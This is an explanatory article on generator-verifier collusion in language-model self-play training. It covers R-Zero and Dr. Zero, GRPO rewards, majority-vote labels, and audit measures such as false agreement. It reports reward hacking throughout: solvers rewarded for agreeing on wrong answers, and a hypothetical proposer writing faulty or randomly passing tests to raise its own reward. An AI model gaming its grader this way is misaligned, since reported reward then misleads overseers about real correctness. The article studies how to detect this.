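# Generator-verifier collusion in self-play training: when a model's self-written problems and its grading drift together

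## How a model trains on problems it writes itself

Self-play training trains a language model on problems that the model, or a copy of it, has written. A proposer writes problems, a solver answers them, and a grading step gives each answer a numerical reward, from which both roles learn. People supply the starting model and the instructions, but in the purest versions they write neither the problems nor the answer key. Generator-verifier collusion is a failure in which the roles that write, solve and grade adapt to the same flaw in the grading, and measured reward rises while correctness does not.

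*SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in programming environments, traces the method to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by playing against itself, and to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. The rules of chess determine who has won, regardless of what the players believe. A mathematics problem in English comes with no such rules, so a language model training by self-play needs another way to judge answers. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) think the name "self-play" doesn't quite fit, because one role's gain need not be the other's loss and the game has no equilibrium. They liken the process to an automatic curriculum, a stream of training problems whose difficulty follows the learner's progress.

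### The shortage of problems

Laboratories want machine-written problems because human-written ones are finite and expensive. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, projected that language models would train on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning needs problems that come with a dependable way to grade answers, and these are scarcer than the raw text covered by that forecast.

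Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and report that one training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. The interviewees found experts easily but had difficulty managing them and checking their work. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) notes that it took 1,000 people with graduate degrees to produce the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. By contrast, *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a system that started with 340 finance questions from experts and generated more than 14,000 new ones.

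Cheap problems don't always save money, because training on them also costs money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. If that estimate is right, training on a bad problem costs more than buying a typical good one.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) makes a longer-range argument that reliance on human annotators is a bottleneck for systems that may eventually surpass human intelligence. This argument is speculative, and the argument from cost does not depend on it.

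### Learning from graded answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, distinguishes methods by where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a tool, such as a checker or a program run, and is often just 0 or 1. Such a tool is an external verifier, meaning that its verdict does not come from a trained model. A judge is a language model or learned reward model that scores an answer without guaranteed access to the truth.

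R-Zero and many related systems turn scores into weight changes by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward the model should expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the estimate from the model's other answers to the same problem. It samples a group of G answers, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives answer i an advantage:

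A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes small.

Suppose the solver makes five attempts, of which two earn 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1.22 and each of the others −0.82. If only one attempt in five succeeds, that attempt gets +2, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. *MagicBeanStalk* calls this the zero-advantage trap, and it explains why difficulty matters so much to people who buy or generate training problems. Several of Barber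 and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The formula contains rewards and nothing else. When a grader accepts a wrong answer, GRPO reinforces it exactly as it would a right one.

*DeepSeekMath* applied the method to about 144,000 existing questions, sampling 64 answers to each, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Self-play uses the same algorithm without the existing questions.

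### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that several later systems copy or use as a baseline. The loop starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer (called the "Challenger" in the paper) and a solver. They train in turns, each while the other stays fixed.

**Training the proposer.** The proposer writes a batch of mathematics questions, and the fixed solver attempts each question ten times. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although no trusted source supplied it. Let p be the share of the ten attempts that match the pseudo-label. The proposer's reward for the question, before deductions, is

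1 − 2|p − 1/2|

This reward peaks at 1 when half the attempts match and falls to 0 when all of them do. If six of the ten answers are "42", then p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. A reward that is higher for problems the solver sometimes but not always gets right is called a frontier reward.

Left alone, a proposer could find one profitable question and write it over and over. R-Zero therefore measures the word overlap between every pair of questions in the batch with BLEU, a score from machine translation, and groups similar questions into clusters. A question in cluster C_k loses

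λ|C_k| / B

where |C_k| is the number of questions in the cluster, B is the number in the batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty (Huang and colleagues use 1). In a batch of 128, membership of a cluster of 16 costs 0.125, which brings the 0.8 above down to 0.675. The final reward cannot fall below zero, and a question in the wrong format gets zero outright.

Huang and colleagues justify aiming for one half with a result from earlier work. The distance between the current solver and an optimal one, measured as a KL divergence, is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a fixed setting of the training objective. This lower bound is largest at p = 1/2, so the solver should learn most from questions with that value. But "optimal" here means optimal at earning the reward, which is given for agreeing with the most common answer. An optimal solver is therefore good at mathematics only to the extent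 that the majority is right.

**Building the training set.** The updated proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a vote among those answers sets the label. A question enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match its label. This check removes questions that look too easy or too hard. Huang and colleagues expect it to remove many defective ones too, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. The proposer is also instructed to state its own answer to each question, but the labels come from the solver's vote.

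The solver trains while the proposer is held fixed. It produces five new answers to each retained question. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the stored label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the solver. The next round begins with the proposer training against the improved solver, which is now held fixed.

### What the method gains

Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, improved from an average of 42.58 to 49.07 on seven mathematics benchmarks over three rounds. Most of the gain came in the first round, which brought the average to 48.06. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 49.18 to 54.69. OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B, which belong to a different model family, gained less, 2.68 and 2.11 points. These scores come from outside the training loop because the benchmarks have their own reference answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o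 to compare the more complicated answers with them.

The exact size of the headline gain is a little uncertain because the seven scores that Huang and colleagues list for the untrained 4B model average 39.5, not the stated 42.58. The scores for the later rounds match their stated averages. The model improved from either starting figure.

Although the proposer wrote only mathematics questions, the 4B model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks also rose, from 26.34 to 31.15. A model trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems scored 2.35 points higher than one trained on the labelled problems alone.

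After these gains, the 4B model's score dropped to 46.52 in the fourth round. The accuracy of its self-made labels had been falling since the first round.

### What a designer can change

R-Zero is one of many designs for this loop, which *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes more generally. The proposer maximises the difficulty of its tasks for the current solver, and the solver maximises its reward on the tasks in a training pool. The two objectives interact only through the pool and the proposer's reward, which depends on the solver's performance. An admission check assigns each proposed task a 1 to admit it to the pool or a 0 to reject it. Designs within this framework differ in the weights, how the proposer is trained and where the grades come from.

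R-Zero keeps separate weights for its two roles, while *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a single model and switches it into the proposer's role with a special prompt. The argument for sharing weights is that skill transfers between the roles. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), for example, the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, its formal mathematical model and the code to solve it, and the solver has to rebuild the model and code from the words alone, so practice at either job plausibly helps with the other.

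In R-Zero's own comparison, by contrast, a version with shared weights peaked at 47.31 after one round and fell to 45.57 by the third, when the two-model version reached its best score. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that a model becomes overconfident when it sets and solves its own problems, but the comparison covers only one 4B model. Even with separate weights, the roles are not strongly independent, because both copies in R-Zero start from the same base model and so begin with the same gaps and habits. The same is true of the proposer and solver in *Dr. Zero* (2026), a system for training search agents.

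The benchmark evidence seems to favor training the proposer. R-Zero's 4B solver scored 44.36 when it learned from an untrained proposer's questions, and 48.06 after one round with a trained proposer. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also found that freezing the proposer lowered the solver's performance across models and benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the questions stop getting harder or more varied, so the solver soon exhausts them. However, a trained proposer learns to produce whatever its reward measures, and if the grader makes systematic mistakes, questions that provoke those mistakes can earn a higher reward. A frozen proposer may write such questions by accident, but it does not learn to write more of them.

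Grades can come from a vote, a judge or an external verifier. A vote needs no outside resource, but it works only where answers are short enough to compare. An external verifier can catch an error that every copy of the model shares. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, runs the proposed programs in Python, but most questions people care about do not come as programs. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a majority vote where checking an answer is about as hard as finding one, and a different method where checking is easier. A judge can score almost anything, including essays and advice, so J-Zero uses one for tasks with no single correct answer.

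The choice matters because the solver depends on the grades. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* normally grades the solver against the proposer's own answers. When random rewards replaced that comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics fell to nearly zero.

A judge can stay fixed or train alongside the other roles. Chu and colleagues argue that a fixed judge limits the solver, because once the solver has learned every distinction the judge can make, further training yields no signal. J-Zero therefore trains the judge too. They acknowledge that this appears circular, since it is unclear what new information could enter if every signal comes from one model. To address this, they train the judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. For instance, a solver's answer ranks above the proposer's answer to the same task, on the grounds that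 only the solver has trained to answer well.

R-Zero has nothing equivalent to those pairs. The solver's vote provides the label for each problem, estimates its difficulty and determines whether it is used for training. The proposer learns from that vote and began as a copy of the solver. If the model they both started from makes the same mistake each time it answers, it is unclear what in the loop would correct the error.

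## What collusion means here and how it is measured

A proposer and a solver collude when the grading signal has a flaw, both earn reward through that flaw, and each one's adaptation to it increases the reward the other can earn from it. This is a stronger condition than sharing a mistake, which two copies of a model can do without either earning reward from it. In the term "generator-verifier collusion", the generator is the proposer. The verifier is often the solver, because in loops such as R-Zero's the solver's answers determine the proposer's reward.

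*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited Dr. Zero, a system for training search agents, for errors of this kind. Dr. Zero's proposer writes a question and a label from a source document, and the solver answers the question five times. If one to four answers match the label, the proposer earns (5 − k)/4, where k is the number of matches. It earns nothing if none or all of them match.

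This invented example shows how that reward can go wrong. From a document about a bridge, the proposer generates a question about when the bridge opened, but labels the answer 1927, the year work began, instead of 1932, the year it opened. If the solver answers 1932 in all five attempts, it never matches the label, and neither role receives a reward. Now suppose the solver has already trained on another question from the same document with the same error in its label, and it answers 1927 in two of the five attempts. The proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The two wrong answers are rewarded and the three correct ones are not, so GRPO makes 1927 more likely next time. The proposer also becomes more likely to write questions with the same error, which further train the solver on it.

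A correctly labelled question that the solver gets right twice would also earn the proposer 0.75. Since both kinds of question earn the same reward, which kind spreads depends on which the proposer produces more easily. The proposer stops earning a reward from an error once all five answers match, but the loop can pick up new errors as old ones stop being rewarded.

The roles can collude without a plan. The only message they exchange is the question, and neither needs to represent what the other is trying to do. Chen and colleagues call the failure "co-cheating" and write that it "does not imply intentional coordination".

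### Failures that look similar

Random label noise, by contrast, gives the solver no pattern to learn, and the solver's own wrong answers seldom match the wrong labels. It does harm mainly by leaving some correct answers unrewarded. *Survive or Collapse* cites an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which training with up to 15% label noise recovered most of the performance of training with clean labels. It also cites a proof by Rad and colleagues that training on a noisy verifier becomes harmful when Youden's index falls below zero. This index is the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Both results assume a fixed set of tasks. In self-play, bad tasks that enter training change what the proposer writes next, and the loops in *Survive or Collapse* broke down while the index for their admission check was still positive.

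A single model can exploit a fixed reward without a proposer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward and learned to give 0 as its final answer to every problem. On a question about a sucrose solution, it reached the correct 68.4 grams in its reasoning but still gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it earned full reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) recorded a similar pattern over a longer training run, in which the agreement reward jumped as accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. Neither case is collusion, because no problem-writing process adapted to the solver.

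*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a closer case, in which one model answers a fixed set of grade-school mathematics questions and judges its own answers. This also falls outside the definition, because the model doesn't write the questions. It is still relevant, because a proposer rewarded through the same judge could learn to write questions on which the judge errs.

Research on AI agents that work together also uses the word "collusion". For example, *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that exchange messages, remember earlier tasks and come to approve each other's work without checking it, also without any intent to deceive. Deliberate coordination would further require the agents to pursue a joint plan. In self-play, the ordinary training reward is enough to link the generator and verifier, without messages, memory of earlier tasks or a joint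 plan.

Finally, a loop can stop improving. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on whichever of its own outputs an automatic verifier accepted. Across four training runs, the average gain in the second round was about a quarter of the first-round gain on an easier set of problems and about half on a harder set, but the model did not get worse. *Survive or Collapse* reports a similar plateau in a loop with a strict admission check, where fewer than 1% of the proposer's late outputs entered the training pool. A plateau in accuracy is evidence of collusion only if measured reward keeps rising.

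### Hard cases

Some systems reward the proposer when the solver fails. *Self-Questioning Language Models* traces this idea to asymmetric self-play, a robotics method that rewarded the proposer when the solver failed at a task and the solver when it succeeded. Such rewards rule out collusion as defined here if they sum to a constant on every question, because any flaw that gives one role more then gives the other less.

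Such a proposer can still cheat alone by writing questions that make the solver fail because they have a wrong label or no answer. *Search Self-play* (2025), which sets up a zero-sum game between search agents, guards against this by giving the solver the documents the proposer found and checking that it can answer without searching.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a more extreme, theoretical strategy. In its system, the proposer inserts bugs into real code, the solver repairs them, and tests grade the repair. A proposer that could edit the tests might write one that passes at random about 20% of the time, close to the solve rate that maximises its expected reward. The solver earns +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, so it would average −0.6 whatever it did. Only the proposer would gain, so this would be one-sided exploitation. The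 paper adds that even a very capable proposer might not find the strategy without some awareness of its own situation.

Many adversarial designs are only partly adversarial. Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero's game as "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum" because the proposer must also keep its tasks valid and varied. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* began with a proposer whose reward was the negative of the solver's average reward. In some runs the solver drifted into answering most queries in Python, which exploited the reward model. This was not collusion, since a higher solver reward meant a lower proposer reward. The remedy was to add a quality score, assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model, to both roles' rewards. Training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But exploiting a flaw in the quality score would raise both rewards, so the remedy allows a form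 of collusion that the zero-sum version did not.

*Survive or Collapse* provides the hardest case for this definition. Its proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate, and in some runs its solver earns reward for agreeing with itself. If all the solver's attempts agree on a wrong answer, the solver earns full reward for agreement and the proposer earns full reward for the solver's failure. Only the solver's reward is flawed, and the proposer's grade may be accurate. It still seems right to call this collusion if the proposer shifts towards questions that produce such agreement, because both rewards depend on the same answers and each role's change then benefits the other. If the proposer's questions stay the same, the solver is exploiting the flaw alone.

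The definition depends on the reward each role receives, so a system can meet it even if the two roles have separate weights. The bridge example needed only a solver that trained on the proposer's labels and a proposer that trained on the solver's scores. Separate weights may make shared errors rarer, especially if the models come from different families. In Dr. Zero, where the proposer and solver share a base model, Chen and colleagues found that even an extra solver used only to score questions gave little protection if it had trained on the same labels.

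Problems can be worthless even when an external verifier never errs. The SWE-RL paper describes a hypothetical proposer that sets only long multiplication and adds digits as the solver improves, which keeps the solve rate wherever the proposer earns the most reward. Every grade is correct, so measured reward reflects correctness and the case isn't collusion under the definition. Training can still be nearly useless, because the solver practises only multiplication. A computer runs the randomly passing test exactly as written, so that test is also an external verifier, but an imperfect one because its verdict has nothing to do with whether the repair works.

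### Counting label-answer pairs

To measure collusion, an auditor compares each label and each solver answer with the truth. Chen and colleagues do this for all five answers to a question, since all five determine the proposer's reward. They use five quantities, each a share of the label-answer pairs:

- **Label truth, T_P:** the label is right.
- **Solver truth, T_S:** the solver's answer is right.
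- **Agreement, A:** the label and the answer match.
- **False agreement, F:** the label and the answer match, and both are wrong.
- **Lost credit, L:** the answer is right but earns nothing because the label is wrong.

Assume that each question has one right answer and that the matching step recognises it in any wording. Every right answer then either matches a right label or loses credit, so the share of pairs in which both are right is T_S − L. Matching pairs are either both right or both wrong, so agreement is that share plus F:

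A = T_S − L + F

Rearranging gives A − T_S = F − L, so agreement overstates the solver's accuracy exactly when false agreement exceeds lost credit. If a question has several right answers, two right answers may not match, and the equation needs another term.

The following counts are invented, and each column describes 100 pairs.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 60 | 62 |
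| Both wrong, same answer (F) | 9 | 20 |
| Only the answer right (L) | 12 | 3 |
| Only the label right | 15 | 9 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 6 |
| **Label truth (T_P)** | 75 | 71 |
| **Solver truth (T_S)** | 72 | 65 |
| **Agreement (A)** | 69 | 82 |

Agreement rises by 13 points even though the solver's accuracy falls by 7, because false agreement rises by 11 points and lost credit falls by 9 (from the equation, 11 + 9 − 7 = 13). Someone who saw only agreement would conclude that training was going well.

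In round one, agreement is slightly lower than solver truth, even though 9 pairs in 100 are false agreements, because lost credit is slightly more common. A small gap between A and T_S therefore doesn't show that the grading is sound, and F and L need to be reported separately. Lost credit can fall either because the labels improved or because the solver stopped giving right answers to wrongly labelled questions.

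In the invented example, it is mostly the latter. Wrong labels rose only from 25 to 29 in 100, but the solver reproduced the wrong label in 9 of 25 pairs (36%) in round one and 20 of 29 (69%) in round two. This copying rate, F divided by (1 − T_P), helps distinguish collusion from random noise. Noisier labels would lower label truth without making the solver much more likely to match the wrong ones.

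Label truth, the share of labels that are correct, is not enough on its own to make that distinction. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) measured it by comparing majority-vote labels on 200 generated questions with human-verified answers. With unrestricted exploration, label truth fell from 83% in round one to 65% in round five. Harder questions might explain part of this serious decline, and the figure does not measure how often a solver repeated the wrong labels.

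Chen and colleagues point out that false agreement can fall because a filter rejects difficult tasks, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the solver has learned more. They also describe it as a diagnostic that isn't, by itself, causal proof of exploitation. To show that each role's adaptation increases the other's reward from exploiting the flaw, researchers need an experiment that changes one role, or its training data, and holds the rest fixed.

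### Judges and self-agreement

A judge accepts or refuses an answer without comparing it with a label. Zhou measures the resulting error by the judge-truth gap, which is the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy of the answers. Let a be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of right answers that it refuses. Then

judge-truth gap = (1 − T_S)a − T_S b

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, which corresponds to F. The second is the share that are right and refused, which corresponds to L. If a solver is right 65% of the time, and a judge accepts 60% of its wrong answers and refuses 10% of its right ones, the gap is 0.21 − 0.065, or 0.145.

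The gap can never exceed 1 − T_S, as Zhou notes, because a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than the solver gets wrong. The limit is 0.35 for this solver, but a solver with 95% accuracy would show a gap of only 0.05 even if the judge accepted everything. The value of a is therefore a better guide than the gap to the judge's weakness when solvers differ in ability.

*Survive or Collapse* uses a related measure for solvers that earn reward by agreeing with themselves. The solver gives 16 answers to a question, and each answer that appears k times earns k/16. The intrinsic-grounded gap is the average reward minus the share of answers that are correct. Suppose 12 answers are "8" and 4 are "6". The average reward is (12 × 12/16 + 4 × 4/16)/16, or 0.625. The gap is 0.375 if 6 is correct (accuracy 0.25) and −0.125 if 8 is correct (accuracy 0.75). The gap is largest, at 1, when all 16 answers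 agree and are wrong.

This gap has the same form as the other two. Each of the 16 answers serves as a label for all 16, including itself, and the average reward is the share of pairs that match. When 6 is correct, F = (12/16)² = 0.5625 and L = (4/16)(12/16) = 0.1875, so the difference is again 0.375.

### Keeping the audit out of training

All these measures except agreement require ground truth, which the loop does not have and cannot get from more agreement. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that consensus offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". An auditor outside the loop has to supply the ground truth, and the auditor's verdicts must never feed back into training.

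If the auditor's verdicts were used to filter questions or adjust rewards, training would favour whatever the auditor accepts, including wrong answers. The auditor would then be another judge with an unmeasured judge-truth gap. Zhou avoids this with a "hidden anchor", an exact-match check against reference answers that never appears in a prompt or a training signal. Chen and colleagues save the documents, labels and answers during training and audit them afterwards.

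Researchers can also feed audit results back into training. If they try many settings and keep the one with the lowest false agreement, they are selecting partly for the auditor's mistakes. Using an audit to repair a training loop is sensible, but the repaired loop then needs a new audit.

Auditors make mistakes even when training cannot exploit them. If those mistakes are unrelated to the loop's errors, they mostly just make the result less exact. Suppose an auditor in the invented example misses 10% of the false agreements and wrongly rejects 5% of the matching pairs that are right. It would report 11.1 false agreements per 100 pairs in round one and 21.1 in round two, when the true figures are 9 and 20. The increase is still obvious. Very low values are harder to trust, because this auditor would report about 3 per 100 even if there were none.

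An auditor that shares the models' errors is much more dangerous. Suppose it accepts three-quarters of the false agreements as correct. It then reports that false agreement rose from about 2 to 5 and solver truth from about 79 to 80, when solver truth actually fell from 72 to 65. The equation cannot expose the error, because it balances for any consistent set of verdicts, right or wrong (here, 80 − 3 + 5 is still 82). The final-round averages that Chen and colleagues report also satisfy it to within rounding, which shows that their figures are consistent but not that their auditor is accurate.

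That auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which built a reference answer from each source document. Having the document gives it an advantage over a model that answers from memory, though it may still misread a passage in the same way as the proposer. Chen and colleagues used a model because human auditors would have had to retrace long chains of evidence for every saved training step. The human-verified answers in *Learning What to Practice* are probably more trustworthy, but they cover only 200 questions.

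GPT-6 Astra left about 14% of pairs unresolved because the document did not support a verdict. This is better than guessing, but it widens the range of possible results. If an auditor finds false agreement in 20% of the pairs it resolves and leaves 14% of all pairs unresolved, the true rate across all pairs could be anywhere from about 17% to 31%.

One remedy is to test the auditor on cases with known answers before using it. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) did this for the 16 programs that check task success in one version of a banking benchmark. Each program had to accept the correct final state of the accounts and reject deliberately bad ones, such as those left by a payment to the wrong recipient or for the wrong amount. Four failed. The researchers finalized the repairs before seeing any of the agents' results, so they could not adjust the checks to suit the outcome.

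## Shared errors in self-made labels

Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes. When the training label comes from a vote among the solver's own answers, a shared mistake can win. The wrong label is then the answer the solver gave most often in that vote, so it is not random noise.

### How a wrong answer wins the vote

In a hypothetical example under R-Zero's rules, the question is how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 6 or by 15. Sixteen are multiples of 6, six are multiples of 15, and three (30, 60 and 90) are multiples of both, so the answer is 16 + 6 − 3 = 19. A solver that habitually multiplies 6 by 15 to find the overlap would notice only 90 and answer 21. In this example, it does so in six of ten attempts and answers 19 in the other four.

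The vote makes 21 the label. Six of the ten answers match it, so the proposer earns 1 − 2|0.6 − 0.5| = 0.8, before any deduction for repetition. Six is also within the permitted range of three to seven, so the question enters the training set. The solver then writes five new answers. If they split in the same proportion, the three answers of 21 each get a reward of 1 and the two answers of 19 each get 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so GRPO gives each 21 an advantage of +0.82 and each 19 an advantage of −1.22. Training therefore makes the wrong answer, 21, more likely and the right answer, 19, less likely.

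In the next round, the proposer trains against a solver that has a stronger habit of making the mistake. Suppose the solver now makes it seven times in ten on similar questions, such as one about multiples of 4 or 10. Those questions still earn the proposer a reward of 0.6 and still enter the training set with wrong labels. Once the mistake appears eight times in ten, the filter rejects the questions as too easy, and at ten in ten the proposer earns nothing for them. R-Zero then stops training the solver on the topic, as if the solver had mastered it, and the mistake stays. Meanwhile, the proposer earns more from other questions on which the same habit produces only five or six of the ten answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) makes the general point that agreement among one solver's answers can't separate easy questions from questions that merely fit its learned biases.

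If six of the answers had been 19 and four had been 21, the same rules would have corrected the habit. Voting strengthens the most common answer, so it helps only when that answer is correct. The correct answer can win without a majority. Suppose four answers are 19 and the other six are 21, 21, 22, 22, 18 and 20. The label is then 19, and the proposer again earns 0.8. The solver is still right four times in ten, as in the first example, but its mistakes are scattered, so no wrong answer gets more than two votes.

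Taking more votes makes a wrong label more likely when the solver gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If only two answers ever occur and each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a vote of ten picks the wrong label about 73% of the time (breaking ties at random), and a vote of 100 picks it about 98% of the time. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the same percentages apply to the right label. Extra attempts reduce the effect of chance but don't change which answer the solver tends to give.

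### Training by vote alone

*Self-Questioning Language Models* grades arithmetic by vote because an answer is about as hard to check as to find. The solver answers each question four times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 unless all four answers agree or all four differ. The paper rejects asking the proposer for an answer key because the two roles share weights and there is no reason to trust one over the other. Programs are much easier to check than to write, so for programming problems the proposer writes five tests, each with an input and an expected output. The solver earns the fraction of tests that its program passes.

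Running a test is an external check, but a model wrote the expected output, so that output is still a pseudo-label. The reward also gives the proposer an incentive to write faulty tests. The proposer receives 1 only when the solver passes some tests and fails others, so it receives nothing if a correct program passes five correct tests. If one of the five tests is faulty and the correct program fails only that one, the proposer receives 1.

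Self-play raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. A related coding model rose from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems. A control run that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations, so formatting alone could account for about 11 of the 16 points gained on the equations. Each figure is the best score at any point in 100 training steps, so a later decline would not show. Freezing the proposer barely changed the multiplication result (93.4%), which suggests that most of that gain came from training the solver rather than from the two roles adapting to each other.

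One of the paper's sample solutions contains the kind of mistake a vote can miss. After 20 training steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated the division as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If the solver usually drops the fraction, most of its attempts will give 235 and earn full reward. The multiplication benchmark would not reveal the problem because it involves no division. The paper acknowledges that a model that keeps converging on the same wrong answer cannot correct it without outside guidance.

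*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al.) reports a collapse in a solver trained only for agreement. R-Zero's rules make this kind of collapse less likely. They keep unanimous questions out of the training set, and the stored labels differ between questions, so a solver that gave one answer to everything would match few of them. But the rules don't protect against a wrong answer that gets six votes in ten.

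### R-Zero's labels over four rounds

Huang and colleagues checked the accuracy of R-Zero's labels twice. The first check took 200 questions from each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The second used 500 questions with reference answers from Google's Gemini, continued to a fourth round, and included the version of R-Zero in which the proposer and solver share weights. The table gives label accuracy and the average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks, both as percentages, for the 4B model.

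| Round | Labels, GPT-4o check | Labels, Gemini check | Benchmark score | Labels, shared weights (Gemini) | Benchmark score, shared weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.06 | 63.4 | 47.31 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.44 | 46.6 | 46.95 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.07 | 32.6 | 45.57 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.52 | 33.8 | 43.89 |

By the third round the two checks differ by 14 points, which is more than sampling error alone can explain. The true accuracy is therefore uncertain, but both checks show a steep decline.

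Some of the decline comes from harder questions. The solver saved after round one scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third round's, a drop of 12 points with no change in the model. Label accuracy fell 16 points over the same rounds. Votes become less reliable on harder questions even if neither role has learned to exploit anything, so the falling label accuracy does not prove collusion. On each round's questions, the voted labels were still more accurate than any single solver that Huang and colleagues tested, although the lead over the best solver shrank from 18 points to 12.5.

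Surprisingly, benchmark scores kept rising for three rounds while the labels got worse. Huang and colleagues argue that label noise is not the main cause of the eventual decline, because no single level of accuracy seems to trigger it. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after round one, when 70.6% of its labels were correct. The 4B model was still improving when fewer than half of its labels were correct. They suggest model collapse instead, in which a model trained only on self-generated data loses diversity or amplifies its own biases.

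This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, but I don't think it shows that the labels are harmless. When a voted label is wrong, it is usually the solver's most common mistake, so training on it amplifies a bias. The accuracy figures also can't show whether the wrong labels come from one systematic error or many unrelated ones, and a single systematic error should be more harmful.

Selvendran and Zhang interpret the same decline as evidence that a single solver's uncertainty stops being a reliable guide to difficulty. However, they trained for only one further round and did not report label accuracy, so their experiment can't settle the matter.

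The version with shared weights had less accurate labels in every round, and by round three only about a third were right. Yet its benchmark score stayed above the untrained model's reported 42.58. A model can apparently keep some of its gains while training on mostly wrong labels, perhaps because part of the gain comes from better formatting, as in the self-questioning control run. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

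### The audit of Dr. Zero

In Dr. Zero, a proposer writes the labels from a source document, so a wrong label isn't automatically the answer the solver already gives most often. The solver has to learn it, and the audit by Chen and colleagues suggests that it did.

The experiment ran the standard loop for three rounds with two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each round had 18 updates to the proposer and 25 to the solver, which trained on 1,600 questions. GPT-6 Astra later audited the saved labels and solver answers from all 129 steps. The figures below are percentages of label-answer pairs, averaged over the 43 steps of each round.

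| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| False agreement, round one | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| False agreement, round three | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| Lost credit, round three | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Label truth, round three | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| Solver truth, round three | 66.9 | 68.9 |
| Agreement, round three | 71.0 | 75.2 |

In round one, lost credit (correct answers marked wrong because the label was wrong) was more common than false agreement (wrong answers that matched a wrong label), so agreement slightly understated the solver's accuracy. Lost credit then fell as false agreement rose, and by round three agreement overstated accuracy by 4.1 points for the 4B solver and 6.3 for the 9B solver. About a quarter of the labels were wrong by then. When the label was wrong, the 4B solver gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time and the 9B solver about 33%. Roughly 9% of the 4B solver's matching answers were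 wrong, as were roughly 12% of the 9B solver's.

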